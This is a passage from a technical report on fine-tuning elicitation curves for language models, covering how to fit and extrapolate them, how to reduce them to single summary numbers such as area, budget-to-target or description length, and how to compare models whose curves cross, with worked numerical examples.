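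GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Format errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The total number of errors correlated more strongly with reasoning errors than with format errors, but this comparison used only four levels of training, too few for the correlations to mean much. An evaluator who saw the early jump and stopped at 100 examples would have measured how fast the model learns the format.

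The choice of score can also make a curve look saturated. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The chat version solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test and the mathematics version solved 46.5 percent. But GPT-4o preferred the chat version's answer 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version's answer 0.24 percent of the time. Measured by GPT-4o's preference, the chat version would seem to have little left to gain.

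Raghavendra and colleagues report that accuracy P grows with the number of examples D as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. A power law like this has no saturation point. Take b = 10 and a score of 0.40 at 1,000 examples, both invented for illustration. The score is 0.47 at 5,000 examples and 0.50 at 10,000, which looks like the end of a curve, but it reaches 0.63 at 100,000. The formula must fail eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 1, and the experiments went no further than 10,000 examples. They do show that gains can continue over the range where many evaluators stop.

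The slow rise may partly come from using three passes at every budget. More passes at the small budgets might have raised the early part of the curve and made the later part flatter.

### Fitting a formula to the measured points

Researchers who want to extend a curve usually fit a formula with a floor. For the loss L after D examples, a common choice is

L(D) = a·D^(−α) + c

where c is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The same shape, turned upside down, can describe accuracy approaching a ceiling. If the formula holds, fitting it to small budgets gives both the saturation point and the final level.

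In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested formulas from this family over an unusually wide range. They fine-tuned 30 models with between 100 million and 7 billion parameters on translation, summarisation and a mixture of instruction tasks, with budgets doubling from 200 examples to about 1.6 million. They trained three times at each budget and searched for good settings each time.

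On a graph with both axes logarithmic, a pure power law is a straight line. The measured losses followed something close to a straight line at large budgets, but at small budgets the curve was flatter. Lin and colleagues call this early stretch the pre-power phase. Standard formulas can't reproduce it, because on such a graph their curves never get steeper. They propose

L(D) = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

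Here E is the floor, β controls how fast new examples help, B sets the scale, and D_l stands for how much of the task the model learned in its original training. While D^β is small compared with D_l, new examples add little to what the model already has, and the loss barely moves. Setting B = 200, D_l = 100, β = 0.5 and E = 1 gives this invented curve:

| Fine-tuning examples | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
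|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 1.83 | 1.37 | 1.13 |

The loss falls by 0.37 between 200 and 2,000 examples and by 0.55 over the next tenfold increase. The gains shrink only after that. A slow start in this model is a sign of prior knowledge, whereas an accuracy curve stuck near chance would suggest nearly the opposite.

The new formula fitted much better than the usual one, with an average error of 0.007 against 0.036 on a logarithmic scale, though both have four adjustable numbers. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases and tries to explain when the transition between them happens.

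For prediction, however, Lin and colleagues don't fit the whole formula, because the fit is unstable when data are limited. They start with the largest budget available, halve it repeatedly until the points no longer fall on a straight line, and then extend that line to the full dataset. This method picked a nearly optimal model for the full dataset with hundreds of times less compute than training every candidate. Choosing the model that scored best after training on a small subset worked badly, and the small-subset ranking was sometimes the reverse of the final one. The method still needs a budget large enough to reach the straight part of the curve, and it predicts loss, which doesn't translate simply into whether a model can complete a task.

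Even a close fit can leave the final score uncertain. Suppose a model scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.67 at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Under the formula with a ceiling, each tenfold increase in examples adds a constant fraction of the previous gain, here 0.7, so the score levels off at about 0.83. Ordinary measurement error could easily shift the last score by 0.01. If that score were 0.66, the predicted ceiling would be 0.75, and if it were 0.68, the ceiling would be 1.00, a perfect score.

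More points help, but the same difficulty occurs in real data. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) used a power law with a floor to model how prediction error falls with the number of labelled reviews. The formula fitted closely, and the result the researchers wanted, the best way to divide their labels between two uses, stayed stable when they resampled the data. But the individual fitted numbers, including the floor, varied substantially. The researchers in the replay study avoided this problem by using their fitted curve only between budgets they had measured, but a saturation claim usually requires extending the curve beyond them.

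### Predicting a curve from 32 labelled examples

Je and Raffel tried to predict a curve without fine-tuning and with almost no labelled data. Their method uses gradients, which give the direction in which training on an example would push the model's weights. If most examples push in similar directions, learning from one should help with the others and the curve should rise early. If the directions conflict, the model should need more data.

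The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and keep the 10 percent on which it is least confident, judged by the average probability it gives to the words of its own answer.
2. Draw 32 of these and label them.
3. Calculate the gradient for each, compare every pair by cosine similarity, and take the median. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
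4. Convert the result to a predicted area with a straight-line formula fitted on other tasks. For Llama, the area is 0.310 plus 0.545 times the median similarity.

When Je and Raffel held out each task in turn, their gradient method predicted the area with an average error of 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare this with an error of 0.391 from assuming that nothing improves before the full 5,000 examples, which is an easy baseline to beat. Always guessing the average of the other tasks would give an error of about 0.13, calculated from the areas they list. The gradient method cuts that by about a third, which is a useful but smaller improvement. Their other candidates, including gradient similarity on randomly chosen examples, had errors between 0.124 and 0.133, about the same as guessing the average.

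They turn the predicted area A into a whole curve by assuming that it has the form n^p. Here n is the position along the logarithmic budget axis, running from 0 to 1 at 5,000 examples, and the height runs from 0 at the zero-shot score to 1 at the best attainable score. The area under n^p between 0 and 1 is 1/(p + 1). Setting this equal to A gives

p = (1 − A)/A

The formula also gives the budget needed to reach any target. For 90 percent of the possible gain, it gives about 400 examples when the area is 0.77 (the highest of the 30 tasks), about 2,100 when it is 0.50, and about 3,700 when it is 0.25. A typical error of 0.086 in the area would move the 2,100 estimate to somewhere between 1,500 and 2,700.

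When the target was 70 percent of human level, starting from the predicted budget led to 219 unnecessary labels on average, compared with 3,860 from labelling everything at the outset. When the target was 95 percent, starting from the predicted budget led to 1,115 unnecessary labels and labelling everything led to 1,699. Starting from the predicted budget usually required one extra training run, while raising the budget step by step required three to five.

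But the formula can't be used to find a saturation point, because Je and Raffel assume that the curve n^p reaches its maximum at exactly 5,000 examples. When the area is below 0.5, as it is on 20 of their 30 tasks, the fitted curve gets steeper to the end and has no plateau. Budget predictions are therefore worse on tasks such as MMLU and MedMCQA, where the model hasn't approached the assumed maximum. The straight-line formula also must be refitted for each model, and the relationship was weaker for the Mistral and Qwen models.

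Gradient similarity might still help to show whether a model has more to learn. Its average across the 30 tasks fell from 0.210 before fine-tuning to 0.108 after 50 examples and 0.095 after 500, so low similarity would suggest that the model is close to saturation. But similarity is also low before training on tasks whose curves rise late, so it can't show on its own whether a curve has stopped rising or only paused.

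### Counting the budget in bits

Raghavendra and colleagues took slow saturation as evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) answer that the question has no meaning until one fixes a performance level and a budget. They measure the budget as the length in bits of a program that adapts the model to the task.

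They write C(T_δ | θ) for the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has free use of a model with weights θ. The model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b

This is close to the earlier definition of having a capability at level p within budget B, with the budget measured in bits instead of examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole curve of performance against program length rather than choosing one pair of numbers that would count as superficial.

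Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they built many and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score. Some programs contain a compressed prompt. Some contain compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them. Others contain an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained beforehand, or all the weights of a fine-tuned model. The model compresses the text, so examples it predicts well take few bits. Software libraries don't count toward a program's length. In general, prompts did best at the shortest lengths, training examples in the middle and adapters at the longest.

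The early part of the curve can be very steep. On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised OLMo3-32B's score to 72.2 percent. A 3,992-bit program raised the smaller OLMo3-7B's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

These figures don't show that fine-tuning on a handful of examples is enough, because the best programs at such lengths were mostly prompts. The code for running a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. The GSM8K result probably means that a short prompt was enough to bring out most of what the 32-billion-parameter model could do.

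With about 1.2 million bits, the size of an ordinary image file, OLMo3-32B reached 78.4 percent. Even the largest programs did not substantially improve on this. Higher scores are possible on this task, since SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 82.8 percent in the same study after its developer's post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that saturating the task may take considerably more information. The plateau therefore reflects a limit of either the methods they tried or the pre-trained model, and the curve can't show which.

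The GSM8K score of the pre-trained version of SmolLM3 levelled off at 58.4 percent, but only once programs reached about 5 × 10^10 bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program amounts to a complete replacement model. OLMo3-7B reached its maximum of 67.6 percent with a program of 5 × 10^6 bits, one ten-thousandth as long.

The SmolLM3 figure is probably much higher than the amount of information required. The researchers trained the replacement model on a dataset that takes about 3 × 10^7 bits. In principle, a program more than a thousand times shorter could produce the same model by containing the dataset and repeating the training. The researchers emphasise that all their program lengths are upper bounds. The final level of a plateau might therefore be reachable with a much smaller budget, and a better program might exceed it.

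The curves for the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and OLMo3-7B were nearly flat from the start, and programs longer than about 10^4 bits made very little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes good performance accessible with far shorter programs. They caution that both models' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which could explain part of the result. To separate out the effect of that data, they also tested the models on translation and another language task.

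The caveat applies to other elicitation curves too. Developers may already have trained a released chat model on thousands of examples of the task, which the evaluator's budget doesn't include. The curve can then be high and flat from zero examples because that earlier training already produced the improvement. A base model gives a cleaner starting point where the developer makes one available.

### From today's models to the next one

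When forecasting dangerous abilities, predicting a rise that will appear only in a future model matters as much as predicting the rest of a current model's curve. Snell and colleagues proposed a way to predict such a rise in 2024. With more fine-tuning data, scores begin to rise at weaker checkpoints, and they tried to extrapolate this shift to find the point where models would succeed with only a few examples in the prompt.

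They measured a checkpoint's general ability by its pretraining loss L, the average error in predicting text during the original training, so a lower loss means a stronger model. Their formula for the score is

P = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

While the loss is above E, the score stays at the base level B. Once it falls below E, the score rises with slope A. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

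E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

They fitted k, α and C to the results of many fine-tuning runs and gave extra weight to the smallest datasets, often a few hundred examples. They then set D to the number of examples in the prompt to predict the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would begin to succeed. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true pretraining loss. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how early they could have made the prediction. They could predict success for models trained with 4.3 times as much computing power as the strongest remaining checkpoint on MMLU, and 3.9 times as much on GSM8K. The factors were 1.9 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 2.3 on CoLA, a test of grammar. On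 GSM8K, one attempt narrowly failed, although the attempts on either side of it succeeded.

They also applied the method to APPS, a hard set of programming problems that every LLaMA 2 model failed almost completely. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check the prediction. They noted that even a factor of four is far smaller than the factor of about 1,000 over which OpenAI had predicted some scores on tasks where models had already begun to succeed.

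The same formula could in principle predict when one model's curve will start to rise. For a checkpoint with loss L, the rise should begin at the budget D where E(D) = L. An evaluator could estimate that budget from stronger checkpoints of the same model, which start to improve with less data, and judge whether a flat curve is likely to rise within the budget available. Snell and colleagues did not test this use, and they caution that their results may not carry over to models with a different architecture or training method.

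Later work suggests that such a threshold varies between training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs of Pythia models at each size, differing only in random seed. The same ability could appear at quite different points in training, although larger models acquired it earlier on average. The study tracked the models through their original training, on tasks with a single test item, so it doesn't test the formula directly. Still, Snell and colleagues used checkpoints from one run for each model size, which may understate the uncertainty.

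Forecasts across tasks can look better than this. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a predictor, trained on a large collection of past experiments, that explained more than 95 percent of the variation in held-out results. But these results came from the same collection, and abilities that appear suddenly were harder to predict than the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsolved the problem of predicting which abilities better prompting or fine-tuning could elicit from a model that doesn't seem to have them.

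## How can a curve be reduced to one number, and what is lost?

A curve measured at five budgets gives five scores for each model and task. Anyone who has to rank twenty models, or write a rule about them, will want one number instead. Each way of getting that number requires choosing which budgets or levels of performance count.

In the formulas below, f(b) is the score after b examples and ℓ(b) is the loss on new examples, which falls as the model improves.

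| Summary | Formula | On the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a budget B | f(B) | Height of the curve at a vertical line |
| Budget to target p | Smallest b with f(b) ≥ p | Where the curve first meets a horizontal line |
| Normalised area, linear axis | (1/B) ∫ f(b) db, from 0 to B | Average height, with every example counting equally |
| Normalised area, logarithmic axis | (1/ln(B/a)) ∫ f(b)/b db, from a to B | Average height, with every tenfold increase counting equally |
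| Area above a loss tolerance ε | Σ max(ℓ(b) − ε, 0), over all b | Region between the loss curve and a horizontal line at ε |

### Fixing the budget or fixing the target

At 100 examples, Model A from the invented table scores 0.55 and Model B scores 0.30. We can't conclude from these scores that A is nearly twice as capable, because nobody knows whether going from 0.30 to 0.55 is twice as hard as getting to 0.30. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) make this objection in *COCO* about optimisation algorithms, which are programs that search for the lowest value of a function. They recommend fixing a target and counting the steps each algorithm needs to reach it, because a statement such as "seven times faster" then has a clear meaning. If an evaluator replaces accuracy with another score that ranks results in the same order, and converts the target to the new score, the budget needed to reach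 it also stays the same.

With straight lines between the measured points, A reaches 0.50 after about 70 examples and B after about 500, which is about seven times as many. If the lines are straight on a logarithmic axis, the figures are about 46 and 278. If only measured budgets count, they are 100 and 1,000. B therefore needs six to ten times as many examples as A, depending on how the evaluator treats budgets between the measured points.

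The choice of target score matters more. For a target of 0.60, A needs 1,000 examples and B needs about 700, so the order reverses.

Le Scao and Rush compared training formats by the average horizontal distance between their curves, which doesn't require choosing a single target score. Any stretch where the other curve is ahead reduces the total. A and B both cover the scores from 0.10 to 0.62, and the average budget over that range is 283 examples for A and 281 for B. By this measure the two models look equally easy to train, although A needs fewer examples for every score up to about 0.58. From there to 0.62, A needs up to 10,000 examples, which cancels its advantage. Le Scao and Rush also found that the average depends on how the scores are scaled. Giving more weight to gains near the top increased the estimated advantage on two of their tasks and reduced it on two others.

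Budgets to target can also be very imprecise where the curve is nearly flat. The standard error calculated earlier for four runs and 500 test questions was 0.033. A gains only 0.05 between 100 and 1,000 examples, so an error of that size changes its estimated budget by a factor of about 4.6. B gains 0.45 over the same range, so the same error changes its estimated budget by a factor of only 1.2.

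The budget at which a learning curve has made half its gain can be very uncertain. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) estimates this budget for small classifiers trained on language models' internal activity. On 143 of 424 curves, the 95 percent interval for the budget spanned more than a factor of ten. Another 68 curves were flat, and the paper gives no half-gain budget for them.

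Some training runs may reach the target while others fail. Hansen and colleagues account for this by simulating restarts. They pick runs at random until one succeeds, then add up the budget used by all of them. Suppose one run in four reaches the target, after 400 steps, and the other three stop at 1,000 steps without reaching it. On average, success then takes 3 × 1,000 + 400 = 3,400 steps. This total is a sensible measure of compute, but it would overstate the number of labelled examples needed, because someone who starts again can reuse the same ones.

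### Prequential code length

When the vertical axis shows loss, the area under the curve has a concrete meaning. A language model assigns a probability p to the correct answer before seeing it, and its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit if p is one half, 2 bits if p is one quarter, and close to zero if the model is nearly certain of the correct answer. By a standard result in information theory, the loss is also roughly the length of the shortest message that could convey the answer to someone with a copy of the same model.

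Donoway and colleagues explain the connection with two people, Alice and Bob. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the first answer, encoded using the model's predictions, and both of them train their copies on it. She then encodes the second answer using the updated model, and so on. By the end, Bob has every answer and an identical trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The total length of her messages is the prequential code length, from "predictive sequential":

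L = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ), for i from 1 to n

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its answer, and pᵢ₋₁ is the probability assigned by the model trained on the first i − 1 examples. Each term, averaged over random draws of examples, is the height of the loss curve at one budget, so the sum is the area under the curve.

Retraining a model after every example would be far too expensive. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes a version that trains at a few sizes and uses each model to encode the whole next block of answers. Suppose the questions have four options and the loss is 2.0 bits before training, 1.5 after 10 examples, 0.8 after 100 and 0.5 after 1,000. The code length for 1,000 answers is then

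10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.5 + 900 × 0.8 = 875 bits.

Linear interpolation between the same four points would give about 706 bits. The block method gives a higher total because it counts each of the last 900 answers as 0.8 bits, even though the model would have been improving throughout. A code length is therefore hard to interpret without the block sizes.

The final model in this example would need 500 bits for 1,000 answers, so the other 375 bits are due to learning. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) divides the area under the curve in the same way, with a horizontal line at the height of the curve's last point. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the part above the line to estimate how many bits it would take to describe the learned model, so a model that is learned quickly counts as simple.

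Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on new examples from the code length, which gives the excess description length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, instead subtract the final model's loss on the training answers and call the remainder the regret. The regret needs no test set, but if the model has memorised its training answers, that loss is close to zero and the regret is nearly the whole code length.

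The total also depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues update one model continuously and add up its losses from the first pass through the data, whereas Marty and colleagues train a new model at each block boundary. The first total corresponds to the curve from checkpoints and the second to the curve from separate runs, and these curves can differ for the reasons given earlier.

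Any summary based on a running total also includes early failures. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) calls this the catch-up phenomenon. One image classifier in the paper predicted labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 examples, but its early predictions were so poor that its total code length only became shorter than that of guessing after 5,000. Someone who will only use the finished model may not care about those early mistakes.

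### Summaries that wait for a target

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) contains the original analysis of how these summaries relate to each other. The paper comes from a neighbouring field and is about how to choose between representations. A representation is the set of numbers that a network produces from an input such as an image. A small second network, called a probe, then learns the task from those numbers. Whitney and colleagues plot the probe's loss against the number of labelled examples and call this the loss-data curve. An elicitation curve measured in loss is the same kind of graph, with a language model in place of the representation and fine-tuning in place of the probe.

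They point out that the usual measures of quality can all be calculated from this graph by fixing the amount of data. The validation score is the height at one dataset size n, and the description length is the area from zero to n. Mutual information is the height with unlimited data. It measures how much the representation reveals about the answer in principle, regardless of how hard the answer is to extract. For example, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the plan it describes, even if nobody can break the code.

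Which representation scores better, or has the better area up to n, can change as n grows. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a parity problem. Each input is a string of d binary digits, and a hidden rule picks out some of the positions. The label is 1 if the digits in those positions add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the correct label, flipped at random with probability α, and the other is the raw string.

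With d = 100 and α = 0.2, a learner with the noisy label is right 80 percent of the time from the start and can never do better. A learner with the raw string is close to chance until it has about 100 examples. It can then solve a system of equations for the hidden rule and answer every question correctly. With 110 random examples, the chance that the equations still don't determine the rule is below one in a thousand. The noisy label therefore gives higher accuracy at 50 examples and lower accuracy at 200, and an evaluator who tested only one of these budgets could not infer the result at the other.

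Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that read the graph along its loss axis instead. The evaluator first chooses a tolerance ε, and a loss of ε or less counts as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that achieves this:

εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

where L(n) is the expected loss after n examples. This is a budget to target stated in terms of loss. The surplus description length adds up the loss above the tolerance:

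SDL = Σ max(L(n) − ε, 0), over n = 1, 2, 3, …

It gives the extra code length from having to learn, compared with using a ready-made predictor whose loss is always ε. Once the curve falls below ε and stays there, more data adds nothing to either measure, but the ordinary description length keeps growing as long as the final model makes any errors.

Whitney and colleagues first tested the measures on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They compared three representations: the raw pixels, the output of an autoencoder trained to compress digit images into eight numbers and rebuild them, and one from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. They trained probes at 20 dataset sizes, with eight random seeds per size, and measured loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Guessing uniformly among the ten digits gives a loss of 2.30, and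 the tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.90 for the correct digit.

| Examples available | Measure | CIFAR features | Raw pixels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Description length | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 60 | Budget to target | > 60 | > 60 | > 60 |
| 60 | Surplus description length | > 117 | > 141 | > 88 |
| 31,936 | Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
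| 31,936 | Description length | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | Budget to target | 3,395 | 31,936 | > 31,936 |
| 31,936 | Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | > 1,705 |

With 60 examples, the autoencoder features look best by both loss and description length. With 31,936 examples, they have the highest loss of the three, but their description length is still slightly shorter than the pixels' because it includes their low loss with few examples.

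When only 60 examples are available, the budget to target is "more than 60" for all three representations. This is a better report than a ranking because it shows that no option is good enough yet and that choosing one would be premature. More data can raise this lower bound or replace it with an exact figure, but won't contradict it, provided that the loss doesn't rise again and the measurements are accurate. The ranking by loss, however, was wrong for anyone with a larger dataset. For a dangerous capability, an evaluator who reports "more than 10,000 examples" instead of "the model can't do it" also lets readers know how far the evaluator looked.

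A lower bound can leave a comparison undecided. The pixels have a surplus of 1,837 and the autoencoder features have a surplus of more than 1,705, so either could be larger. The autoencoder's total is still growing by about 0.03 per example, and if its loss stayed the same, it would overtake the pixels' total after roughly 4,400 more examples.

The budgets are also less precise than they look, because each is the smallest tested size at which the loss met the target. Each tested size was about 1.57 times the one before, so the true budget is between about 2,170 and 3,395 examples for the CIFAR features and between about 20,400 and 31,936 for the pixels, even before counting chance error. Reaching the target with the pixels could therefore take anywhere from 6 to 15 times as many examples as with the features.

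A second experiment used ELMo, an early language model, to label words by part of speech. With 461 examples, the lowest layer had the shortest description length, at 885 against 1,009 and 1,018 for the two layers above. With 474,838 examples, it had the longest, at 92,403 against 52,649 and 65,469. The ranking by loss was more stable here, as the middle layer had the lowest loss at both sizes, though only by 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.1, the middle layer needed 237,967 examples and the top layer 474,838, while the lowest layer needed more than were available.

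These measures remove the dependence on dataset size, but the ranking depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.75, the autoencoder features would need at most 60 examples and the other two would need more, which is the reverse of the order at a tolerance of 0.1. Whitney and colleagues want the application's requirements to determine the tolerance, such as a design that needs 80 percent accuracy. For research benchmarks, they suggest using the loss of a large model trained on the full raw dataset, so that the target is known to be achievable. They accept that the score at a fixed dataset size may be the right measure when no more data will be available.

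For A and B, we can use the error rate as the loss. If each model answers every new question before training on it, the area above the tolerance ε is the number of mistakes the model makes beyond those of a model with a constant error rate of ε. With a tolerance of 0.50, A makes about 6 extra mistakes and B about 72. With a tolerance of 0.30, B makes about 212 and A more than 947, since A's error rate is still above 0.30 at 10,000 examples.

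### Choosing the axis for the area

The normalised area needs no target, but it does need a horizontal axis. On a linear axis from 0 to 10,000 examples, with straight lines between the measured points, the four stretches of Model A's curve contribute

(10 × 0.25 + 90 × 0.475 + 900 × 0.575 + 9,000 × 0.61) / 10,000 ≈ 0.61.

The same calculation gives 0.79 for B. On a logarithmic axis, the range has to start above zero, because zero has no logarithm. From 10 to 10,000 it covers three tenfold increases of equal width, so A's area is

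(0.475 + 0.575 + 0.61) / 3 ≈ 0.55

and B's is 0.51. The order has reversed with no change in the data.

The area under a curve is a weighted average of scores, and the axis sets the weights. On the linear axis, 90 percent of the weight lies between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, where B is better, and only 1 percent lies on budgets up to 100. On the logarithmic axis, the range from 10 to 100 counts as much as the range from 1,000 to 10,000. A linear axis would suit someone who thinks every budget up to 10,000 is equally likely, and a logarithmic axis would suit someone who thinks a budget in the tens is as likely as one in the thousands. Papers can be unclear about which axis they mean. Je and Raffel define their area with a formula that weights every example equally but calculate it on a logarithmic axis.

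The limits and the rescaling matter as well:

| How the area is calculated | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Linear, 0 to 10,000 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Logarithmic, 10 to 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic, 10 to 100,000, if both stay level after 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Linear, 0 to 10,000, each model rescaled from its zero-shot score to its own best | 0.97 | 0.87 |

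Rescaling each model's performance to its own best puts A ahead on the linear axis because A gets close to its modest maximum early. This can be useful for measuring how quickly a model reaches its own limit, but it hides that B's limit is much higher.

It is also possible to choose an axis between linear and logarithmic. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (2022) reports on a contest in which programs had 20 minutes to learn a task. The organisers plotted the score against time t, and placed each time at

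x(t) = ln(1 + t/t₀) / ln(1 + T/t₀)

where T is the full time allowed and t₀ is a constant, set to 60 seconds. This axis includes zero. As t₀ shrinks towards zero, the area approaches the score at the very start, and as t₀ grows it approaches the ordinary average over time. Changing t₀ reversed the order of two contestants on one dataset, but the average ranking over ten datasets hardly moved. Averaging over many tasks may therefore make the choice of axis less important, though a safety evaluator often cares about one task in particular. Applied to A and B with examples in place of time, a t₀ of 10 puts A ahead by 0.53 to 0.50, and a t₀ of 100 puts B ahead by 0.62 to 0.57.

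Early points can dominate a logarithmic area. In *On the Evaluation Criterions for the Active Learning Processes*, Nikulin (2011) criticised a contest he had entered that used this kind of area for scoring. Entrants bought labels in batches. Nikulin started with one labelled example and bought 50 more. The interval covering that first purchase had a weight of 5.67, while the next two purchases of similar size had weights of 1 and 0.58. On one dataset he accidentally submitted the same predictions twice, so his second score showed no progress. He calculated that a second score halfway between the first and third would have raised his total from 0.652 to 0.684.

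Nikulin then recalculated his results as if he had submitted only his first and last predictions. His score rose on five of the six datasets, in one case from 0.283 to 0.394, because a straight line had replaced measured points that lay below it. His final predictions were no better. An evaluator who measures few budgets can get a misleading area in the same way, so the evaluator's report should list the budgets. Nikulin's remedy was to leave the smallest training sets out of the score, since he thought nobody in industry should make decisions on so few labels. That would be a poor rule for dangerous capabilities, because the most worrying ones are those that appear after as few as ten examples.

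Even when every choice is stated, readers can infer little about the curve's shape from the area. A model that scored 0.55 at every budget from 10 to 10,000 would have the same logarithmic area as Model A, which rises from 0.40 to 0.62.

### What each summary is fit for

| Question | Suitable summary | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| What could someone with a known budget get from the model? | Score at that budget | The budget and the interval around the score |
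| How much training does it take to reach a level that matters? | Budget to target | The target, the method of interpolation and the largest budget tested |
| Which of many models or tasks does better overall, when no single budget or target stands out? | Normalised area | The axis, both limits, any rescaling and the measured budgets |
| How much does the model have to learn before it is good enough? | Area above a loss tolerance | The tolerance, the unit of loss and the block sizes |

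For judging danger, the score at a given budget and the budget needed to reach a target score are usually the better choices, because a reader can compare them with a particular person's resources or a particular level of harm, which isn't possible with a normalised area such as 0.55.

Code lengths also measure how well the model predicts a reference answer word by word, but in tasks with open-ended answers, such as writing a laboratory plan or a computer program, an answer can be correct without resembling the reference. Fine-tuning might shorten the code length by many bits by teaching the model the style of the reference answers, without changing its success rate.

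## Which model is more capable when their curves cross?

Model A scores higher than Model B after 100 fine-tuning examples and lower after 1,000. "Which is more capable?" has no answer for these two models until someone names a budget. The ranking is clear only under dominance, when one curve lies at or above the other at every budget in the range. Model M dominates model N up to a budget B if

f_M(b) ≥ f_N(b) for every b ≤ B

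with a strict inequality for at least one b. M then scores at least as high as N at any budget and reaches any target at least as early. Its area is also at least as large on either axis. The exception is an area rescaled to each model's own best score, which can favour a model with a low ceiling.

A finding of dominance applies only to the range of budgets tested. Model A is ahead of model B at every budget up to 100, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported that A dominates B.

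Measured curves can also cross by chance when one model is truly better at every budget. Suppose one model is ahead by 0.02 at all five budgets. Each score has a standard error of 0.033, as calculated earlier, so the gap between two models has a standard error of about 0.047. If the errors are independent, the measured curves will cross in about 87 percent of comparisons. A crossing is therefore weak evidence that the models' true order changes, unless each model leads by more than the error at some budget. A and B meet this condition, since A leads by 0.25 at 100 examples and B by 0.15 at 1,000.

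### Locating the crossing point

The gap between A and B changes by 0.40 from 100 to 1,000 examples and reaches zero after the first 0.25 of that change, or 62.5 percent of the way along. If the curves are straight on a logarithmic axis, the crossing point is

100 × 10^0.625 ≈ 420 examples.

If they are straight on a linear axis, it is about 660.

Measurement error makes the crossing point even less certain. A gap of less than two standard errors, here about 0.093, is too small to rank the models. The gap is that small from about 250 to 720 examples on the logarithmic axis, and from about 450 to 870 on the linear axis. Reporting a crossing at "420 examples" is therefore far too precise. It is fairer to say that A leads up to about 250 examples, B leads from about 870, and the order in between is uncertain.

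Measuring one more budget is of limited help. At 320 examples the expected gap is about 0.05, roughly one standard error, so either model could easily score higher. The new point would still help to choose between the two ways of interpolating. Using the same shuffles and test questions for both models makes the comparison more precise, because some of the random variation in their scores then cancels out.

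### How often simpler learners cross

Researchers have known since the 1970s that learning curves can cross, which is sometimes called the "scissor effect". Viering and Loog consider a study by Perlich, Provost and Simonoff perhaps the most convincing evidence. It compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, with decision trees, which split the data by a series of questions. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression better when there were few examples and the tree better when there were many. One would expect this if the tree, as the more flexible method, needs more data but can fit more complicated patterns. Ng and Jordan found that the curves for logistic regression and naive Bayes, another simple classifier, crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

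These counts may be too low, because some curves would cross only with more data than the dataset contains. Perlich and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper claiming that learning curves don't cross. Viering and Loog also mention a claim that deep networks' curves don't cross, but leave open that there may be exceptions.

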